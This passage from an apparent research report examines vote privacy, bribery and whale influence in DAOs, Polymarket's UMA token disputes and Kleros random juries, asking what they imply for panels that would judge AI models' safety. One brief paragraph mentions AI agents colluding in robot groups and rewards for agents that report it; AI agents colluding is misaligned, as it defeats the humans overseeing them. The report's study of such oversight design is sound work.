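Another commenter on Buterin's post suggested that a buyer could point a camera at the voter's screen, which none of these proofs would prevent. Buterin replied that blocking purely online bribery would bring most of the benefit, and that a voter being watched could use a different computer.

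### How totals reveal votes

When votes have different weights, the published totals can reveal how people voted even if every ballot is secret. In an example from Breckenridge and colleagues, Alice's vote has a weight of 1.2 and everyone else's a weight of 1. The totals are 1,507 for yes and 2,510.2 for no. Only Alice could have contributed the 0.2, so she voted no.

The researchers tested how often this happens using 3,844 past proposals from 31 DAOs. The real votes were public, so they could treat the ballots as secret, try to work out the votes from the totals and each voter's weight, and check their answers. They relied on two facts. First, a voter with more tokens than an option's total can't have voted for it. Second, token balances often run to 18 decimal places, so usually only one combination of voters adds up to the published total.

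They identified at least one person's vote on 81.0% of the proposals and every vote on 29.2%. Where they identified any votes, those votes made up 85.1% of the voting weight on average. On proposals with 45 or fewer voters, the method recovered every vote 90.1% of the time and failed only where people with identical weights had voted differently. Having more voters didn't guarantee privacy. When one side won by more than 90 percentage points, the method for finding whales exposed 88.0% of the voting weight in Arbitrum but only 38.1% in Aavegotchi. Aavegotchi has about a tenth as many voters, but its votes are less concentrated.

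If every member of an AI panel has one vote, the totals reveal individual votes mainly when the result is unanimous. That could happen often on the three-person panels proposed in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. Weighting votes by expertise or track record, as Chaffer and colleagues suggest, could reveal far more individual votes. Using a few round weights that many members share would reduce this risk.

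### What the totals are worth to a briber

Breckenridge and colleagues measure this leak by its effect on the price of bribery. They define B-privacy as the smallest total bribe that gives an attacker a chosen probability of getting the result they want, given what the organizers publish.

The earlier rule that a self-interested voter accepts a bribe when *B* > *D* × *p* assumes that the buyer can see how she voted. A buyer who sees only the totals will sometimes pay people who disobeyed and refuse people who complied. If voting as instructed raises her chance of receiving the bribe by *α*, she accepts when

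$$\alpha B > D \times p$$

With public votes, *α* is 1. If it falls to 0.1, the bribe has to be ten times as large.

If the organizers announce only the winner, the buyer's best option is to pay people when its side wins. A voter then affects her own payment only if her vote decides the result, so *α* equals *p* and the condition becomes *B* > *D*. The minimum bribe no longer falls as each vote becomes less likely to decide the result. In the example with 1,000 voters, announcing only the winner raises the minimum from 1 point per person to 100.

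Announcing only the winner also hides the margin and the turnout, which people may need in order to trust the result. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the true winner along with totals that have random noise added. In their main test, the noise was less than 10% of the total voting weight 95% of the time. Across 2,503 proposals in 27 DAOs, the estimated cost of bribery was 3.5 times as high on average.

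That figure includes the benefit of having a secret ballot at all, because the experiment compares noisy totals with publishing every individual vote. It also comes from a model in which voters care only about their own payoffs and the buyer can predict each unbribed vote with about 84% confidence.

The gains were also largest in four DAOs where, on average, more than ten voters would have had to switch sides to change a result. In the others, fewer than five could have changed it, and noise helped much less because it couldn't hide how the largest token holders voted. In one vote with 556 voters, the buyer's best strategy was to bribe only 16 of them even when all votes were public, and fewer when they weren't. An AI panel with equal votes would be more like the four DAOs that benefited most.

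### What secrecy hides from honest observers

Secret ballots also make collusion harder to detect. Researchers estimate voting blocs from public voting records, so they would lose their main source of data. After the Compound attack, people could see that most of the votes in favor had arrived in a late burst. With secret ballots, they would have seen a burst of votes but not which side it supported.

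Public votes can mislead observers too. Austgen and colleagues cite interviews in which DAO participants described voting with influential members to protect their reputations. A public voting bloc may therefore consist of people who would have disagreed in private.

The case for secrecy is strongest for randomly chosen members of the public, because they don't answer to anyone for their votes. It is weaker for delegates, whose supporters need to know how they vote. A MACI coordinator could search the secret votes for blocs, but voters would have to trust it not to share its findings with vote buyers.

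### Paying informers

A reward might persuade a member of a cartel to reveal what outsiders can't see. Large panels are safer than small ones partly because a briber has to approach more people, any of whom might inform. If each person approached has an independent 1% chance of informing, a briber who approaches five people has a 95% chance of avoiding exposure, while one who approaches 501 has less than a 1% chance.

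*Proof of Diligence* (2024) applies the idea to people paid to check a blockchain network's calculations. They can collude by sharing one answer instead of each doing the work, and can put up deposits that they lose if they break the agreement. The network offers a reward to the first member who reports the cartel. The informer can still submit the agreed answer and so keep their deposit. Other members earn less once someone exposes them, which makes joining less attractive.

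*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes anonymous rewards for AI agents that report collusion in groups of robots. The informer puts up a deposit, and the system's manager places the reward in a smart contract. The contract pays automatically if the manager confirms the collusion, so the manager can't then refuse to pay. Any such reward has to be smaller than what the exposed members lose, or a group of friends could stage a cartel, report it and split the money.

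Cartels can deter informers with their own penalties. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no informer scheme is unconditionally secure against colluders who can coordinate freely and punish defectors, even if informers are anonymous and can identify everyone involved. A cartel may not need to know who informed, because it can make the return of every member's deposit depend on nobody informing.

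Their own scheme, in which an informer submits cryptographic proof of the collusion, requires only a small deposit from participants. If breaking the system takes k colluders, the scheme can protect against a cartel whose own deposit is roughly k times larger. If the same ratio held for a panel that took 501 people to capture, a $10 deposit would protect against a cartel deposit of about $5,000.

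A Dark DAO would be especially hard to expose this way because its members don't know who else belongs. An informer could reveal the offer she received, but not the names of other members or how many votes the cartel controlled.

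## Polymarket disputes decided by UMA token holders

On Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, token holders vote on what has already happened. Judging whether an AI model passed a safety test is more like this than like voting on what a DAO should do. Some of the bets are about AI, such as one in UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) on which company will have the best AI model by the end of August.

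Bettors on Polymarket buy shares in an answer, usually yes or no. Each share in the right answer pays $1 and the others pay nothing, so a price of 11 cents means traders give the answer roughly an 11% chance. When people disagree about which answer was right, Polymarket leaves the decision to holders of UMA, a token from a separate project run by the company Risk Labs.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

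Polymarket's *Resolution* describes the procedure:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can challenge the answer within two hours by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the answer is final.
3. After a challenge, someone proposes an answer again. A second challenge sends the question to UMA holders.
4. Both sides argue on the chat service Discord for a day or two, and voting then takes about two days.

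Whoever loses the vote forfeits the bond, and half of it goes to the other side. Someone who challenges twice to force a vote therefore risks about $1,500.

Voters deposit their tokens as a stake, and each staked token counts as one vote. Under UMA's *DVM 2.0*, an answer wins only if at least 5 million tokens vote and holders of 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question goes to another round. Anyone who picked a losing answer or didn't vote loses 0.1% of their stake, a penalty called slashing. The voters who picked the winning answer divide the slashed tokens.

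Votes stay encrypted until voting closes. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says this is meant to make each holder vote independently. But voters can still announce their choice on Discord.

### Why voters follow the expected majority

UMA slashes the stakes of voters on the losing side without checking the result against the facts, so voters do best by choosing whichever answer wins. This makes the vote a Schelling game, which rewards voters for matching the majority, on the theory that strangers will expect each other to choose the truth. Kleros, an online court of randomly drawn jurors, relies on the same theory.

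The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. Hochgürtel's *Guessing Is Not Judging* gives the example of two people who have to meet in New York without arranging a place or time. Many would pick Times Square at noon, because they expect the other person to think of it too. Voters can coordinate on the truth in the same way when it is obvious. Hochgürtel objects that people seldom dispute obvious questions, and that voters who expect others to share a mistaken answer have a reason to vote for it.

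A large holder can make one answer stand out. Suppose a holder with 30% of the stake announces that it will vote yes. If the other voters split evenly, yes wins with 65%, while no can win only if about 93% of them choose it. A voter who thinks the answer is no will then usually do better by voting yes, and each voter who does so makes yes a safer vote for the others.

*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes how quickly expectations moved in a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. The price of yes climbed to 96.5 cents without any fresh news, apparently because a voter with about 10% of the vote had announced a yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then published a notice that credible reports did not agree that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to no.

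Slashing costs a voter little on any one question, but the losses add up over a year. A voter with a million staked UMA, worth $510,000 at the May 2026 price, would lose $510 for picking the wrong side, which won't deter someone with a $200,000 bet on the result. In 2023, UMA set the penalty so that someone who missed every vote for a year would lose about as much as staking paid, then an estimated 28–32% a year. That implies around 300 votes a year. By spring 2026, nearly 2,000 Polymarket contracts had gone through this process in a year, according to Bloomberg figures in Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. A voter who sided with the minority in 15% of them would lose roughly the whole year's reward at the 2023 reward rate.

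Slashing therefore does little to stop a voter with a big bet, but it puts pressure on regular voters who often disagree with the majority. These incentives don't depend on tokens. If an AI company paid raters for agreeing with each other, a rater who noticed a danger the others had missed would lose money by reporting it.

### Three disputed bets

In early 2025, bettors put about $7 million into a market on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's proposed minerals deal. In March, UMA token holders upheld a "yes" resolution, although there was no agreement and Polymarket had told voters it was too early to settle the question. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* says a large UMA holder swayed the outcome by casting many yes votes. Jakobson, in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to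 Oracle Whale*, also traces the result to one holder.

Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its own guidance, but it refused refunds on the grounds that "this wasn't a market failure". This is the clearest of the three cases because the answer was factually wrong. The whale's motive is less clear, since deciding the vote doesn't prove that the whale had bet on yes.

The second market was on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. It drew $237 million, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). In late June, Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which some news outlets called a suit. UMA holders resolved the market as "no". Losing bettors alleged that large token holders had voted to protect their own bets. The result alone is weak evidence for that,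 since people can honestly disagree about whether the outfit was a suit. On a question this ambiguous, a voter also has little basis for a decision except how the largest holders are likely to vote.

The third dispute concerned Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy that holds large amounts of bitcoin. Traders bet on whether the company would sell any by May 31, 2026, and the market had drawn more than $60 million in trades by the time the dispute went to a vote. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million, between May 26 and May 31 but didn't disclose the sale until June 1. Yes bettors argued that the date of the sale should decide the outcome. Polymarket published a notice saying that nobody had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation didn't count. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*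 (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to no.

The analyst Eric Conner accused whales of exploiting ambiguous rules to save their positions. The sale took place before the deadline, and Polymarket published its reading of the rules before the vote. The 98.6% majority could mean that the rules were clear, or that voters all expected each other to follow Polymarket's reading.

Polymarket states in its documentation that its notices can't change the fundamental intent of a question. UMA token holders ignored its guidance on Ukraine but sided with it on Strategy and on the Trump–Xi call. If an AI company could tell a panel how to read the rules while the panel was judging its model, the company might get the verdict it wanted without buying any votes.

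### Who votes, and what they have bet

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of blockchain data, which Mint reprinted as *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026). According to a summary of the analysis in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026), the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome.

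Bloomberg counted nine wallets that cast roughly half of the UMA votes on Polymarket disputes over three years. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes Bloomberg's finding that the nine "have essentially always voted together and for the winning position". The wallets may belong to one owner or to several who coordinate, but independent voters would also agree nearly all the time if most disputes were easy, and slashing gives them another reason to agree. We can't tell which explanation is right from the voting record alone, just as matching votes among Arbitrum delegates couldn't prove collusion. Whatever the explanation, no other answer can reach 65% when a group with half the stake votes together.

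In early June, Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed that 332 voters had committed 6.4 million tokens so far in one round, and that 17 of them accounted for 93.8% of those tokens.

Barron's found far more conflicts of interest than the Journal. In its random sample of 50 disputes from a recent four-month period, 36 (72%) involved voters with active bets on the outcome, compared with 20% in the Journal's analysis. Chance can't explain a gap that large in a sample of 50. The two newspapers may have used different periods or different ways of linking voting wallets to betting accounts. Both could still have missed voters who bet from wallets not linked to them.

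In all 36 disputes, the voters with bets voted for the side they had bet on. They may have voted to win their bets, but they may also have voted sincerely, since someone who believes the answer is no will both bet on no and vote for it. A better test of whether bets sway votes would compare how voters with and without bets answered the same question.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". The results may well be the same without those votes, but that doesn't show how much those voters influenced others, for example by announcing their votes on Discord. Polymarket replied that slashing penalizes incorrect votes and that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the past year. But some disputed markets are very large. Outlook Money reports that the 230 contracts settled this way in April 2026 had more than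 $1 billion in trading volume.

Some complaints surely come from bettors who lost because they misread the rules. Polymarket warns that a market's detailed rules, not its title, decide the answer. Misreading might explain many Strategy bettors' complaints, but it can't explain those about the Ukraine market, where Polymarket itself agreed with the losers.

UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding bets in them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". AI oversight faces a milder version of this problem, because many of the people who best understand AI models work for AI companies or own shares in them. But a panel can ask its members to declare their interests and remove those who lie, which is hard to do when voters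 are anonymous wallets.

### What it would cost to buy a verdict

UMA says its design keeps the price of 51% of all tokens above the profit from corrupting a vote. Barron's found in May 2026 that all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, so 51% would have cost about $23.5 million at the quoted price.

An attacker doesn't need 51% of all tokens, because most tokens aren't staked. In early June the stake was 19.8 million UMA, and an answer needed 12.85 million to win. Those 12.85 million tokens were worth about $6.6 million at the May price. An attacker who bought them from existing voters would control the result. One who bought unstaked tokens would need more, because adding them raises the total. With *x* new tokens,

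$$\frac{x}{19.8 + x} \geq 0.65$$

which gives about 36.7 million tokens, or $18.7 million. This assumes that all the existing voters oppose the attacker. If half of them followed it, the attacker would need only about 8.5 million new tokens, worth $4.3 million.

Buying that many tokens would cost far more than it would at the quoted price. The 36.7 million tokens are more than half of the unstaked tokens in circulation, so the purchase would drive up the price long before it was complete. The tokens would probably also lose value after a corrupt vote. UMA has traditionally assumed that their price would fall to zero, but admits in its FAQ that this is "probably not entirely true". Voters must therefore wait seven days to withdraw their stake, which gives the price time to fall.

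Trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, because a share adds to the volume each time it changes hands. The attacker's winnings depend on how many shares in the wrong answer it can buy at a low price. At 10 cents a share, it would gain 90 cents on each, so recovering $18.7 million would take about 21 million shares. Buying that many would raise the price and might alert other bettors. If the UMA tokens kept half their value, about 10 million shares would be enough. The attacker could also use the same stake on several markets at once. Betmoar's dashboard listed nine markets in its June snapshot.

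So buying enough tokens to rig one bet would be difficult, though it might be worthwhile in the largest markets. People who already hold many tokens are a more realistic threat. Someone with a million UMA would lose about $51,000 if a scandal cut the price by 10%, and would profit if a wrong answer won them more than that. There is no good evidence that anyone bought tokens to win the vote in any of the three disputed bets.

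Some of UMA's rules make attacks harder than on Arbitrum, while others make them easier. The seven-day wait prevents anyone from voting with a flash loan. A wallet can vote for only one staking wallet, which makes it harder to run a business like LobbyFi, although UMA says that others could build pooled voting on top of its system. But UMA accepts new tokens until voting ends, whereas Arbitrum records balances in advance. A large UMA holder could therefore wait to see which questions were worth attacking.

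The protection also shrinks when the token loses value, even if the bets grow. At UMA's peak price of $33.77 in February 2021, 12.85 million tokens would have cost about $434 million. If an AI oversight body's security depended on a token's price, the cost of capturing it could also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The list of approved proposers

In August 2025, UMA holders approved a change that lets Polymarket limit who can propose answers. The first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) says the list included employees of Risk Labs and Polymarket, along with users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy.

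The change targeted careless proposals. Over the previous three months, proposers who qualified for the list had been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. UMA said people sometimes encouraged newcomers to propose wrong answers, then challenged those answers to collect part of the newcomers' bonds.

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month after Polymarket began using the list on September 5. These figures compare one month with the one before, so some of the drop could have other causes. UMA then lowered the requirement to five proposals, and by November the list had 177 addresses. The improvement in disputes didn't last, at least in absolute numbers. Outlook Money reports that contracts settled by vote rose from 79 to 230 in the six months to April 2026, though much of that may be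 due to Polymarket's growth.

The list restricts only the first step, and only in markets where Polymarket chooses to use it. Anyone can still challenge an answer, and anyone with staked UMA can vote. A whale who wants a wrong answer can challenge the correct one twice and then vote as before. The Block suggested that the change was likely a response to incidents involving whales. Critics said that clearer rules for each market would do more to prevent disputes.

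The list of approved proposers matters more for the more than 99% of markets that never reach a vote, because a proposer's answer becomes final if nobody challenges it within two hours. An AI oversight body that let a small staff draft its verdicts would similarly depend on outsiders checking the drafts in time.

### Since June 2026

The disputes soon grew larger. In June 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reported that a market on a permanent US-Iran peace deal had gone into dispute after the two countries announced an interim agreement. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*, traders had put more than $120 million into the contract with a June 15 deadline. Its rules required a clear sign that hostilities had ended for good.

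UMA holders decided that the answer was yes. Losing bettors told Calcalist that the parties didn't formally sign until June 17, and that before the deadline they had agreed only to keep negotiating a final ceasefire. In the Strategy market, a disclosure made one day late hadn't counted. Both rulings could be right because the two markets had different rules, but a token vote comes without written reasons that would let anyone check. The lack of reasons would be a serious gap in AI oversight if later panels were supposed to treat a ruling as precedent.

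Some bettors who lost over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling threatened to sue, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*. Vigna's *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (July 2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses Polymarket of using a process open to manipulation.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process "messy" in March and promised fixes, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure* mentions that Polymarket's own planned token may replace UMA in settling disputes. That would change who holds the votes but wouldn't by itself stop whales or voters with bets from influencing the result. UMA remains in use for now, and OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes a new contract that connects it to the latest version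 of Polymarket's software. In early December, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that another market was in final review after two proposals were challenged.

Polymarket's rivals don't use token votes. Kalshi settles disputes itself under rules filed with a US regulator, and its customers have to trust the company. On Hyperliquid, software reads the answer from a source specified in advance. That could work for an AI model's score on a fixed test, but someone would have to decide beforehand what counts as passing. In the Strategy market, the software would have needed a rule stating whether the sale or its disclosure had to happen in May.

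## Kleros, a court of randomly drawn jurors

Kleros, an online court on Ethereum, gives each dispute to a few jurors drawn at random. A large token holder can improve its odds of sitting on a particular jury but can't guarantee a seat. On Polymarket, by contrast, anyone with staked UMA can vote on every dispute, so a large holder can always vote on disputes over markets it has bet on.

*Kleros*, a 2022 reply to a critic, counts 1,365 resolved disputes and 779 jurors. Sharma, who wrote it, is a member of the cooperative behind the court. The cases concern things like insurance claims and entries on lists, so they provide little evidence about whether jurors could judge an AI system well. But the arithmetic of small random juries applies directly to proposals such as the three-person panels in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*.

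### How a case reaches a verdict

*Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes a court in which people who want to be jurors stake PNK, the court's token, in a subcourt that suits their skills. When a dispute comes in, software picks staked tokens at random and their owners become the jury. Someone with 10% of the stake can expect 10% of the seats, and can be drawn twice and get two votes. Kleros allows this because a limit of one vote per account would reward people for splitting their tokens among many accounts.

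The jurors read the evidence and vote, and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose each of three jurors is due a fee of 10 and risks a deposit of 20. If they split two to one, the juror in the minority loses the deposit. The other two share it along with the 30 in fees, so they get 25 each.

The losing party can appeal to a new jury with twice as many seats plus one, so a case can go from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and 31. After enough appeals it moves to a more general court, where more people have staked tokens. The last ruling settles the payments in every round. If it agrees with the lone dissenter on the first jury, she collects all the fees and both of the other deposits, 70 in total. Jurors therefore have a reason to predict what a later, larger jury would decide instead of going along with the other two jurors, but only if they expect somebody to appeal.

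Appeal fees grow with the size of the jury, and a rich party could keep appealing until its opponent ran out of money. Kleros lets outsiders pay the fees for a side they expect to win. If that side wins, they get a share of what the other side's backers paid.

### The odds of capturing a jury

If an attacker holds a share *q* of the stake, its chance of getting a majority on a jury of *n* is

$$P(q,n) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

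With three jurors, the attacker needs at least two seats, so the chance is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. For *q* = 0.3, that gives 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%.

| Attacker's share of the stake | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors | 31 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| 49% | 48.5% | 47.8% | 46.9% | 45.5% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 87.2% |

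Appeals are a good defense against an attacker with 30% of the stake but nearly useless against one with 49%. They help an attacker with more than half, who can appeal each loss until the jury is large enough to make a win likely.

According to *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), about 25% of the voting power was behind the wrong Polymarket verdict on the Ukraine minerals deal. The same share would control a randomly drawn jury of three 15.6% of the time and a jury of 31 about 0.1% of the time.

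A 21.6% chance of controlling a panel is a bigger problem if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose 30% of the people eligible for a three-person AI panel are corrupt, and a developer can resubmit a slightly changed model to a new panel each month. The corrupt members would have a 52% chance of controlling at least one of the first three panels. If each panel had 31 members, the chance would be about 3%.

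The same formula gives the chance that honest jurors reach the right answer. Schuh calculates that if each juror is right 55% of the time, a jury of three is right 57% of the time and a jury of 31 is right 71% of the time. If each juror is right less than half the time, a larger jury does worse. These calculations assume that jurors make mistakes independently. If all 31 jurors on a panel judging an AI relied on the same misleading test report from its developer, they might be little better than one juror.

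Accord, Schuh's design for a similar court on the Solana blockchain, gives each account at most one seat on a jury. This limits a large token holder only if they keep all their tokens in one account. Schuh acknowledges that one person can hold several accounts, and lets each court require a credential, such as a professional license or proof of being a unique person. A court that requires one depends on whoever issues the credentials.

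### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Because Kleros pays jurors for agreeing with the final ruling, it is exposed to an odd kind of bribe. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits the idea to Andrew Miller. Take a simple Schelling game with no deposits, in which voters earn 10 for matching the majority. A briber promises 11 to everyone who votes for the wrong answer, payable only if the wrong answer loses. A voter then faces these payoffs:

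| | Right answer wins | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the right answer | 10 | 0 |
| Vote for the wrong answer | 11 (from the briber) | 10 |

In both columns, voters earn more by voting wrongly. If they all do so, the wrong answer wins and the briber owes nothing. Voters don't have to believe that the attack will work, because the briber compensates them if it fails. Drawing jurors at random doesn't help much, since the briber can address the offer to whoever gets drawn.

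The briber does need to convince voters that it could pay. On a panel of 1,001, up to 500 people could vote for the wrong answer and still lose, so the briber would have to lock up 5,500 where voters could see it.

Deposits make the required bribe larger. When the three jurors have fees of 10 and deposits of 20, a juror who expects the other two to vote correctly gives up 10 and loses 20 by voting wrongly, so she needs a bribe of more than 30. If she expects the other two to take the bribe and a later jury to overturn them, voting wrongly means giving up the 70 she would receive as the dissenter and losing 20, so she needs more than 90. To make voting wrongly the better choice in every case, the briber would have to offer each juror 91 and have 273 ready, for a jury that earns 30 in fees. Each appeal adds jurors whom the offer has to cover, which raises the budget the briber must show, but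 a successful attack still costs only the use of that money while it is locked up.

Buterin also considers whether voters could take the briber's money and still defeat the attack. If 49% voted for the wrong answer, the right answer would still win and the 49% would collect the bribe. But each voter would do better by always voting wrongly than by following the plan, so the plan would fail. He prefers Paul Sztorc's idea of requiring large deposits and taking more from the minority when the vote is close, so that penalties are highest when an attack is about to succeed.

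*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even the simple game may be somewhat resistant to bribery because other people can offer bribes too. Suppose someone who would suffer from the wrong verdict promises to pay 12 to everyone who votes for the right answer, but only if that answer loses. A voter now does best by voting against whichever answer she expects to win. The attack becomes riskier, because the attacker can no longer be sure of the result and one of the two bribers will have to pay. However, the outcome may then depend more on who has the larger budget than on the evidence.

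As a last resort, Lesaege and colleagues propose splitting the token. After the final appeal, all PNK holders would vote on the case and state how much support a breakaway version of Kleros would need before they would join it. If enough of them reject the verdict, they leave with a new version of the token, and the attacker keeps a majority of the old one. The attacker's tokens lose most of their value if users follow the breakaway group. But the corrupt verdict still stands in the original case, so an attacker who gains more from it than the tokens were worth still profits. Holders also have to tell an attack from an honest disagreement, which could produce an equally narrow vote. When the paper came out in 2021, Kleros had no formal mechanism for a split, although holders could have organized one themselves.

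Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin mining has the same theoretical weakness but has survived, perhaps because enough people act out of more than narrow self-interest. He thought Schelling games might also work in practice.

### Doges on Trial

Kleros tested its court in 2018 with real money. People submitted images to a list of "doges", an internet meme based on a Shiba Inu. Anyone could challenge an image, and jurors then decided whether it showed a doge. To attract attackers, Kleros offered 2 ETH and a CryptoKitty (a collectible digital cat) to anyone who got a cat onto the list, and later raised the prize to 50 ETH.

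Kleros' *Doges on Trial* reports that by October 23, 2018, people had submitted 1,035 images and challengers had disputed 135 of them. Jurors had cast 905 votes for about 0.01 ETH each. Of 189 rounds of voting, 155 were unanimous.

Only 49 accounts staked tokens over the whole period. In the median session, the largest account held 32% of the stake, enough to control a jury of three about 24% of the time. In a quarter of sessions, it held at least 46%. Kleros concluded that the pilot had held up "pretty well" against majority attacks, but when one account often holds nearly half the stake, the system depends heavily on that account behaving well.

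Some attackers tried bribery. CoinDesk (2018) reports that Tristan Roberts posted a picture of a cat and offered jurors 0.3 ETH to break the rules, but gave up because the bribes would have cost more than the prize. If each bought vote cost 0.3 ETH, a majority of the first jury would have cost 0.6 ETH, and holding the verdict through two appeals would have cost 4.2 ETH, about twice the 2 ETH prize. At the same price, holding it through a jury of 31 would have cost 9 ETH, less than a fifth of the later 50 ETH prize. The failed attempt shows that escalating appeals can make bribery unprofitable when the prize is small, but not that jurors would refuse bribes in a case worth millions.

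Others made p+epsilon offers. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports "a fair amount of resistance" to such attacks and to majority attacks. Sharma goes further and writes that the game theory has been "demonstrated to work against bribery attacks". One pilot with few jurors, small prizes and questions that most people could answer at a glance is weak evidence for that claim.

Kleros also checked whether a bot could have profited by always voting "not doge", the choice in 70% of votes. Counting only deposits, the bot would have had a net loss of 48.9 deposits. Jurors win deposits only when other jurors lose them, so the bot would have won none by agreeing with a unanimous jury and would have had little to offset its losses when it was wrong. A bot that always voted "doge" would have had a net loss of 78.3 deposits. On harder questions, honest jurors lose deposits too, and Kleros (2026) describes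 research on reducing their risk in ambiguous cases.

Some of the submitted images were ambiguous. One was a portrait of Leonardo Loredan, a doge in the older sense of a ruler of Venice. Kleros observed that a juror who knew the word's history might still vote "not doge" if she expected the others not to know it. Another 11 disputed images showed both a Shiba Inu and a cat. The court's policy required only that an image contain a doge, which these did. Jurors let two of them onto the list early on but rejected the other nine, increasingly by unanimous vote. Kleros describes this as a sort of precedent, and it also means that jurors' expectations of each other had replaced the written rule. An AI panel paid the same way could drift from its safety standard without anyone attacking it.

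### The 50 ETH prize

A user called Ricky got an image onto the list without bribing anyone, because nobody challenged it. Ricky then revealed that the animal was a cat, supplied photographs from other angles as proof, and claimed the 50 ETH. Coopérative Kleros, the company behind the court, refused to pay. Its rules required a picture to "clearly display a doge or a cat", and it argued that nobody could tell which animal the image showed.

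Both sides agreed to let Kleros jurors decide, and the jurors ruled for Kleros. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* argues that the ruling was wrong. It reads the rule as excluding animals that were hard to see, such as one only a few pixels wide, and this animal was plainly visible. It adds that making the submitter prove what the animal was would defeat the purpose of testing whether the crowd could tell. A commenter on the article found the wording more ambiguous but still thought the better arguments favored paying.

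Kleros had designed the test, written the rules, refused the claim and supplied the court. The jurors had all staked PNK, so they had a financial interest in the project whose money was at stake. This doesn't prove that they voted for their own benefit, since the rule was unclear, but their verdict isn't independent evidence that Ricky failed to beat the system. Ricky also found a gap that better juries wouldn't have closed, because an image nobody challenged never reached a jury. An AI oversight body that reviews only the models someone objects to would have the same gap.

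### A disputed majority in the insurance cases

In 2022 one of Kleros' founders was accused of capturing a subcourt. The cases came from Unslashed Finance, an insurer funded by people who deposit cryptocurrency. These depositors lose money when the insurer pays claims, so they have a conflict of interest in deciding which claims are valid. Kleros' *How the UST Depeg Opened a New Chapter* explains that Unslashed therefore sends disputed claims to Kleros jurors. By then Unslashed had received 84 claims, 82 of them in the weeks after the stablecoin UST collapsed that May.

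In *The Kleros experiment has failed*, the trader Avraham Eisenberg, writing as deepfivalue, alleged that linked accounts held more than half the votes in several rounds and used them to reject claims. He wrote that the accounts also had hundreds of ETH in Unslashed's insurance pool. One of them had bought the name clesaege.eth, which Eisenberg took as a sign that the accounts belonged to Clément Lesaege, a Kleros co-founder and the first author of its 2021 paper.

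Eisenberg discloses that he was involved in the main case, number 1170. He says Unslashed published a policy with a ten-day waiting period several days after someone had filed a claim. He alleges that someone using one of the linked accounts told jurors the policy had been available earlier. In another case, two of the linked accounts voted against a claimant, but one later changed its vote and the claim succeeded. This is evidence against a plan to reject every claim, but it doesn't show who controlled the accounts.

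The closest thing to a direct answer is a Telegram reply quoted in the forum thread *Transparency report for $PNK*, which doesn't name the speaker. The speaker said that little PNK was staked at the time and that Eisenberg was "a serious attacker", so they had encouraged people to stake more. The reply doesn't address who owned the accounts or whether the owners had money in the insurance pool. The forum member who posted it found the explanation reasonable but saw strong evidence that someone on the core team had increased their stake in the subcourt, and asked why Kleros hadn't disclosed this.

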